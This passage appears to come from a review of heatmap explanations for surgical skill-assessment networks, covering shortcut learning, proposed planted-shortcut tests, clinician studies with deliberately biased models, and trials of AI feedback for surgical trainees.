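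Accuracy alone can easily miss such problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, so the score stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere. The dark corners occupied a separate part of the image and were clearly not part of a mole. The melanoma paper rightly concludes that heat on a clinically irrelevant region is a reason to ignore the prediction, but that heat on the lesion doesn't show that the network learned anything clinically meaningful.

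In the closest surgical example, *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry*, Wang, Czempiel and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify staff from cameras in the room. On one dataset of simulated operations with five people, the network reached 96.9% accuracy. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted heads and feet, and it could recognise people by the street shoes under their gowns.

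On a more realistic dataset of 13 people, where clothing was more uniform, accuracy fell to 73.2% and the maps became diffuse. A network that used only 3D shape and movement still reached 85.8%. Wang and colleagues didn't cover the shoes and measure the effect, so the maps suggest that the network relied on shoes but don't prove it. The diffuse maps are also a warning for skill assessment, because the network was still right about most people but its maps no longer clearly indicated how.

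### Reading many maps together

Finding shortcuts by eye is slow because experts have to review large sets of maps, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes. Several recent methods try to automate this review. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with outlines of the objects in each image. On photographs, its summaries revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images.

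Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare a model suspected of using an attribute, such as a patient's sex, with two other models. One is trained on the same task with data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and the other is trained to predict the attribute. The method divides every image into regions, ranks them by average heat and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the suspect model's ranking is similar to the attribute model's, and the balanced model's isn't, the suspect model may be using the attribute.

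In tests on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations varied with how strongly the attribute and label were linked in the training data. They could also distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones, and didn't require the cue to be visible to a person. Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that summaries over a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that change location or occur only in some images. It instead groups similar maps, then masks or suppresses the suspicious regions to see whether the model's performance changes.

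The three-network comparison would be difficult to apply to surgeon identity. In JIGSAWS, no surgeon appears under two experience levels, so no training set drawn from it can balance identity and level. The comparison could work for the recording session in AIxSuture, because the same skill level can occur before and after training. But a network that recognises the session and one that rates skill might both rank the hands and instruments first for different reasons, so matching locations would be weak evidence that the two networks use the same cue.

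### Where shortcuts in skill data would appear

The table sorts some possible shortcuts by whether a faithful heatmap could expose them.

| Cue | Where the heat would fall | Could a heatmap expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logo, time stamp or label in the frame | On the mark | Yes |
| Background objects that differ between sessions | On the objects | Yes, if the viewer knows they differ |
| Colour or wear of the practice pad | On the pad | Sometimes, but damage to the pad is also evidence of skill |
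| A surgeon's glove, or the colour of the suture | On the hand or thread | Rarely, because heat there looks sensible |
| Camera position or zoom | At the edges, over the whole frame or on the instruments | Rarely |
| Lighting, blur or compression | Everywhere | Rarely |
| A surgeon's personal habits | On the instruments | No |
| Pace and smoothness | On the instruments, while they move | No |
| Total duration | Nowhere in particular | No |

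Some datasets rule out particular shortcuts. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) reports that JIGSAWS shows every trial from the same viewpoint, without camera movement or zoom. According to *Automatic alignment of surgical videos using kinematic data* (2019), all eight of its surgeons were right-handed, so a model can't use handedness to tell them apart.

Pace and smoothness are partly what raters mean by skill, so a network that uses them isn't necessarily taking a shortcut.

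Cues that affect the whole frame can vanish from the map when software rescales it. Suppose an "expert" map has four segments. Brightness adds 3 to each segment, and a skilled movement adds 0.2 to the first. The map is $(3.2, 3, 3, 3)$ and its average is 3.05, so brightness supplies 98% of the evidence. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the map becomes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and highlights only the skilled movement. Publishing the unscaled values would show that every segment has a high value, but wouldn't identify brightness as the cause.

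A researcher could adapt the 2018 label test to surgeon identity by shuffling the experience levels of the eight JIGSAWS surgeons instead of the labels of individual trials. A novice might then be labelled an "expert" in every trial. There are 420 ways to label the surgeons as four novices, two intermediates and two experts, including the true one. The researcher would train networks on several false assignments that differ widely from the true one, and test them by holding out one trial from each surgeon.

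If these networks also came close to 100% accuracy, the high scores on JIGSAWS could come entirely from recognising surgeons. If their maps highlighted the instruments as neatly as the real classifier's maps do, heat on the instruments would not be evidence that the real classifier relies on skill either.

### A planted-shortcut test for a skill classifier

Nobody appears to have published a planted-shortcut test of heatmaps on a surgical skill classifier. The closest work is *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, in which Kiyasseh and colleagues checked for a natural shortcut by testing whether SAIS used a surgeon's experience as a proxy for skill. After they adjusted for the number of robotic operations each surgeon had performed, the model's output still predicted the skill level, with an odds ratio of 2.27.

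They also retrained SAIS on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips from less and more experienced surgeons. The reliability of its low-skill ratings still differed between the two groups, and they conclude that SAIS is unlikely to depend on features specific to experience. The retraining shows that experience can't be the whole explanation for the difference, but it doesn't rule out that SAIS relies partly on such features. The check didn't involve heatmaps.

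AIxSuture would suit a planted test because its camera is fixed and both videos of a student stay on the same side of the split. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose two cues. One is a coloured square in a corner, at least 32 by 32 pixels so that it can fill one cell of an I3D map. The other is a slight brightening of the whole frame.
2. For each cue, train ten networks with the cue in every "proficient" training video and nowhere else.
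3. Train ten more with the cue in a random half of the videos at every skill level. These networks see the cue just as clearly, but it doesn't help them.
4. Train ten networks on the original videos. This makes 50 training runs in total.
5. Confirm what each network relies on by adding the cue to test videos that it doesn't rate "proficient". With 30 such videos and the thresholds of the 2022 study, at least 26 would have to change to "proficient" for a network to count as relying on the cue, and at most two for it to count as normal.
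6. Compute the "proficient" map, and its difference from the map of each other class, for every test video with and without the cue. Measure the share of positive heat on the square before any rescaling.

An I3D map has 49 cells per time step, so heat spread at random would put about 2% on a square that fills one cell. Including the three neighbouring cells, in case the heat lands slightly off target, raises this to 8%. The maps would pass for this cue if they put far more than 8% of their heat on these four cells for the networks that rely on the square, but not for the networks that had learned to ignore it. If the maps put little heat there for the relying networks, that would be a miss. If they put a large share there for the other networks, that would be a false alarm, and would mean that the maps mark conspicuous objects whether or not the networks use them.

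The analysis should count each network, not each frame, as one observation. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* that ignoring the structure of surgical video data can make results look more certain than they are.

Researchers can measure heat on the square only if they already know to look there. To test whether maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut, someone who knows nothing about the square could use only the maps to sort ten networks that rely on it from ten that don't. A person who guessed would get 15 or more of the 20 right about 2% of the time. The sorting should be done once with maps of videos that contain the square and once with maps of videos that don't, since an ordinary user may never map a video that contains the shortcut.

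The usual rescaled maps would probably fail on the brightened videos. If the maps highlighted the square but did not reveal the brightening, developers could use them to look for stray marks in the frame but not to rule out shortcuts in general. Real shortcuts are also likely to be less reliable than a square that appears in every "proficient" video and no others. Repeating the test with the square in 70% of "proficient" videos and 30% of the rest would show whether the maps still reveal a cue that the network uses only part of the time.

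## What heatmaps and other explanations do for surgeons, trainees and clinicians

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if it helps someone learn faster or judge better, and tests on the network can't show that. No published trial appears to have given surgical trainees feedback from class activation maps. The closest evidence comes from studies of clinicians who saw heatmaps on medical images and of trainees who received other kinds of AI feedback.

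### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. For each case, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

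Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations. Malcom and Smith describe these as heatmaps on the X-ray in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

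| Model | Heatmap | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have slightly lowered accuracy or restored more than half of the accuracy lost because of the biased models.

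These shortcuts should have been relatively easy to spot. Michigan Engineering shows a case in which the heatmap clearly highlighted an area outside the lungs and the patient didn't have pneumonia, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. If a skill classifier recognised surgeons by their handling habits, the heatmap would highlight the instruments, and an examiner would have even less reason to be suspicious. A developer who compares hundreds of maps is more likely to find a pattern than a clinician who looks at one patient at a time.

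Later findings are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, mainly whether clinicians would accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance.

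Two of the larger studies in the review used heatmaps:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps brought this to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.
- Forty-five emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate.

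Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such measurements. In another reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output.

### Trainees who received AI feedback

At Johns Hopkins University, Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, compared AI feedback with video-based coaching. Their explanations were not class activation maps and did not explain a model's skill rating. The system measured how students held their hands and compared the results with those of five experts:

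1. Software located the hands and tools in the student's video, and a network identified five gestures, such as passing the needle and laying the knot.
2. For each gesture and each hand, the system averaged two measures: how far the palm faced up or down, and the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger.
3. It selected the three averages that differed most from the experts'.
4. For each one, the student saw a clip of an expert performing that gesture, with a sentence saying whether the student's average was higher or lower than the experts'.

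Twelve medical students with some suturing experience completed four trials of four stitches each. After the second trial, half received this feedback and half watched an expert place a complete suture. Both groups saw their material again before the last trial.

The researchers measured each student's gap from the experts on the three selected averages:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|\text{student's average} - \text{experts' average}|}{\text{experts' average}}$$

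Between the second and fourth trials, the mean gap shrank by 0.46 in the AI group and grew by 0.55 in the video group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.254). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.9 to 0.9 for the difference, so the AI feedback could have helped a lot or done some harm. Students in both groups became more confident and found the feedback about equally useful.

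Even a significant result would not have shown that the students sutured better. The outcome was how closely their hands matched the experts' on the measures targeted by the AI feedback, and only the students themselves rated their skill. Gomez and colleagues also note that their measurements ignored depth and that averages can hide changes within a gesture.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Video Feedback to Improve Novice Performance on Robotic Suturing Skills*, by Ma, Kiyasseh and colleagues, reports the trial that comes closest to testing feedback that points to a particular moment in a video. Forty-two people with no robotic surgery experience completed two rounds of suturing. Between rounds, the feedback group received an AI assessment of their skill and watched specific clips from their first round. The control group watched randomly selected clips of themselves.

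Needle handling improved by 0.30 points in the feedback group and fell by 0.02 in the control group (p = 0.018). Needle driving improved by 0.17 in the feedback group and fell by 0.40 in the control group, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.074). The benefit in needle handling was clearest among people who scored in the lower half in the first round.

This result is encouraging, but the feedback group received an assessment and selected clips that the control group did not. The assessment alone might have produced the improvement. To measure what a heatmap adds, researchers could give every trainee the same kind of score, then show clips chosen using the heatmap to one group, random clips to another, and clips chosen by a surgeon to a third. Raters who don't know which group each trainee was in would score the next performance. Each group would need about 64 trainees to give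 the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

Other AI tutoring systems have done about as well as human instructors in simulations. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (2024), 97 trainees practised removing simulated brain tumours. Those who received real-time AI feedback had better composite performance scores than those taught in person or given no real-time feedback. Blinded experts gave the AI and in-person groups similar OSATS ratings (4.30 and 4.11).

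*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised OSATS ratings by 0.20 on a seven-point scale, but the evidence was of low certainty and came mainly from one study with a high risk of bias. Trainees also reported more extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort that goes into handling the instruction rather than learning the skill. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 trial in which automated assessment did not seem to speed up early learning.

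### From a hot moment to advice

The novice's heatmap that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published highlighted the pulling of the suture, but it didn't show what, if anything, was wrong with the pull. A trainee who pulls too slowly needs different advice from one who pulls too forcefully, and a trainee whose pull was correct but resembled something novices in the training data often did needs no advice about it.

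Adding up the features loses this distinction. For example, a network might have one feature that responds to hesitation and another that responds to abrupt movement, each with a weight of 1 for "novice". In segment 1 their values are 3 and 0, and in segment 2 they are 0 and 3. The class activation map has the value 3 in both segments, although the trainee should keep moving in the first and slow down in the second. A developer could plot the two contributions separately, but learned features are unlabeled, so someone would first have to find out what each one responds to.

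Quarez, Elliot and colleagues (2024), in *ReCAP*, make a similar criticism of earlier skill models, including the maps of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2019). They argue that these models can locate an event without showing whether the problem was tissue damage or inefficient movement. This is a little unfair to the 2019 maps, which at least identify the OSATS item, since each item has its own map. But a value on one of those maps doesn't correspond to a written level on the rating form, so the trainee can't look up what it means.

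### Scores for every 2.5 seconds

ReCAP gives each 2.5-second segment of a JIGSAWS trial a score on several OSATS items, using the robot's motion data. A low score can then be matched to the form's description of poor performance. The score for the whole trial is the average over the segments:

$$\hat{y}_n = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\hat{y}_{n,s}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{n,s}$ is the score for item $n$ in segment $s$, and $S$ is the number of segments. As with a class activation map, the parts add up exactly to the output. But the model carries information forward between segments, so a low score in one segment may partly reflect something that happened earlier.

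The exact sum doesn't make the individual scores correct either, because the training data had no segment ratings. Segment scores of 2 and 4 fit a trial rated 3 as well as scores of 4 and 2 do. Averaging also understates rare serious errors, as Quarez and colleagues recognise. If 39 segments score 4 and one in which the surgeon tears tissue scores 1, the average is about 3.9.

Quarez and colleagues asked one consultant surgeon to agree or disagree with segment labels of "poor", "average" or "good" in nine videos. Without telling the surgeon, they gave two of the videos random labels. The surgeon agreed with 77% of the model's labels but also with 69% of the random ones, so the 77% is weaker support for the model than it would seem on its own. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but they had expected only about 33% agreement with random labels and acknowledge that the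 validation has serious limitations.

### Naming a motion measure

ExpOS, the open-surgery model of Papo and colleagues, combines an attention timeline with SHAP values for measures such as speed and completion time. In suturing, the most influential measure was the proportion of time the forceps were still, which raised the predicted score as it increased. In knot tying, the predicted score was higher when the right hand moved faster with less acceleration.

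These explanations are more specific than a highlighted segment on a heatmap, but they aren't necessarily good advice. SHAP estimates how a measure affects the model's prediction, not what would happen if a trainee changed it. Better surgeons may keep their forceps still because they have already placed them well. A trainee who simply held the forceps still for longer might get a higher score without suturing any better.

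ExpOS also needs its own faithfulness tests. Papo and colleagues report none, and they report no tests with trainees. Testing the whole-video measures would be easier than deleting parts of a video, because each measure enters the model as a separate number. A researcher could replace a trial's completion time with a typical value, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the score changes as expected from the SHAP value. Unusual combinations, such as a very short trial with very slow hands, would need care because the training data may not include them. The attention timeline would still need masking tests.

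The Johns Hopkins feedback reports a measured difference from experts rather than a model's reasons, so it needs a different check, which is whether the measurements are accurate and whether changing what was measured improves the suture.

### Must a model explain itself?

Some surgeons want explanations as a condition of using AI. Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025), in *Can surgeons trust AI?*, argue that surgeons often have no time to question a recommendation and so must be able to rely on it. They think surgeons should understand why a model produced its output and how uncertain that output is, though the model need not be perfectly accurate. They also expect explanations to help surgeons voice doubts about particular recommendations, and suggest that biases may be easier to detect in image models because people can inspect the highlighted areas.

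*Unveiling the Algorithm* (2025) takes the opposing view that a high-stakes tool can deserve trust through rigorous validation, monitoring and institutional safeguards, even if its explanations are coarse. It also argues that a perfectly transparent model can still be biased, poorly validated or easy to game, in which case surgeons shouldn't trust it.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports the second view when the aim is to prevent wrong decisions. Their heatmaps exposed a bias, as Brandenburg and colleagues hope heatmaps will, but clinicians' accuracy barely recovered. Testing the model on older patients without pneumonia would have revealed the bias without relying on each clinician to notice it.

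But validation covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and a trainee who fails an assessment may reasonably ask why, even if the model is almost always right. A useful answer would cite a rubric item and a video clip, so that an examiner could defend or overturn the result by watching the surgery, without relying on a heatmap.

### What a wrong explanation costs

How good an explanation needs to be depends on who will act on it and whether anyone will catch a mistake.

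| Use | Possible error | Cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing a coach to a clip | The clip shows nothing useful | A little of the coach's time | Coaches find the selected clips more useful than random ones |
| Feedback without a coach | The trainee changes a movement that was correct | Practice that builds a bad habit | A randomised trial with independent ratings of skill |
| Auditing a model for shortcuts | The maps look sensible but the model uses a shortcut | A flawed model goes into use | Tests with planted shortcuts, and masking to confirm suspicions |
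| Supporting a certification decision | The examiner accepts a wrong score because the map looks convincing | An unready surgeon passes, or a competent one fails | Accuracy on new surgeons and hospitals, and proof that maps help examiners catch wrong scores |

A heatmap's limitations matter least in coaching, because the coach can add what the map leaves out by watching the clip, deciding whether anything was wrong and explaining how to fix it. There is some evidence from other AI systems for combining AI with an expert in this way. Consultant360 reports a randomised trial of 88 medical students in which expert teaching informed by AI led to better performance than an AI tutor alone. Errors matter more if the coach watches only the selected clips.

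Without a coach, trainees have to interpret the map themselves, and novices are the least able to tell when it is wrong. Some trainees may also receive worse feedback than others. Kiyasseh and colleagues found an "explanation bias" between groups of surgeons, which they then reduced with TWIX.

Even an unreliable heatmap can be worth checking in an audit, because ruling out a false alarm takes only a masking experiment. Maps with no suspicious highlights are much weaker evidence about whether a model uses shortcuts, because many shortcuts don't produce such highlights.

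In certification, a convincing heatmap next to the score may sway an examiner, even if the model was intended only for low-stakes feedback, as VBA-Net was. Researchers could measure this by giving examiners a mixture of correct and incorrect scores, showing heatmaps to a random half of the examiners, and counting how many incorrect scores each group overrules. They should also count the correct scores each group overrules, since examiners whom the heatmaps made doubt every score would overrule more incorrect ones too.
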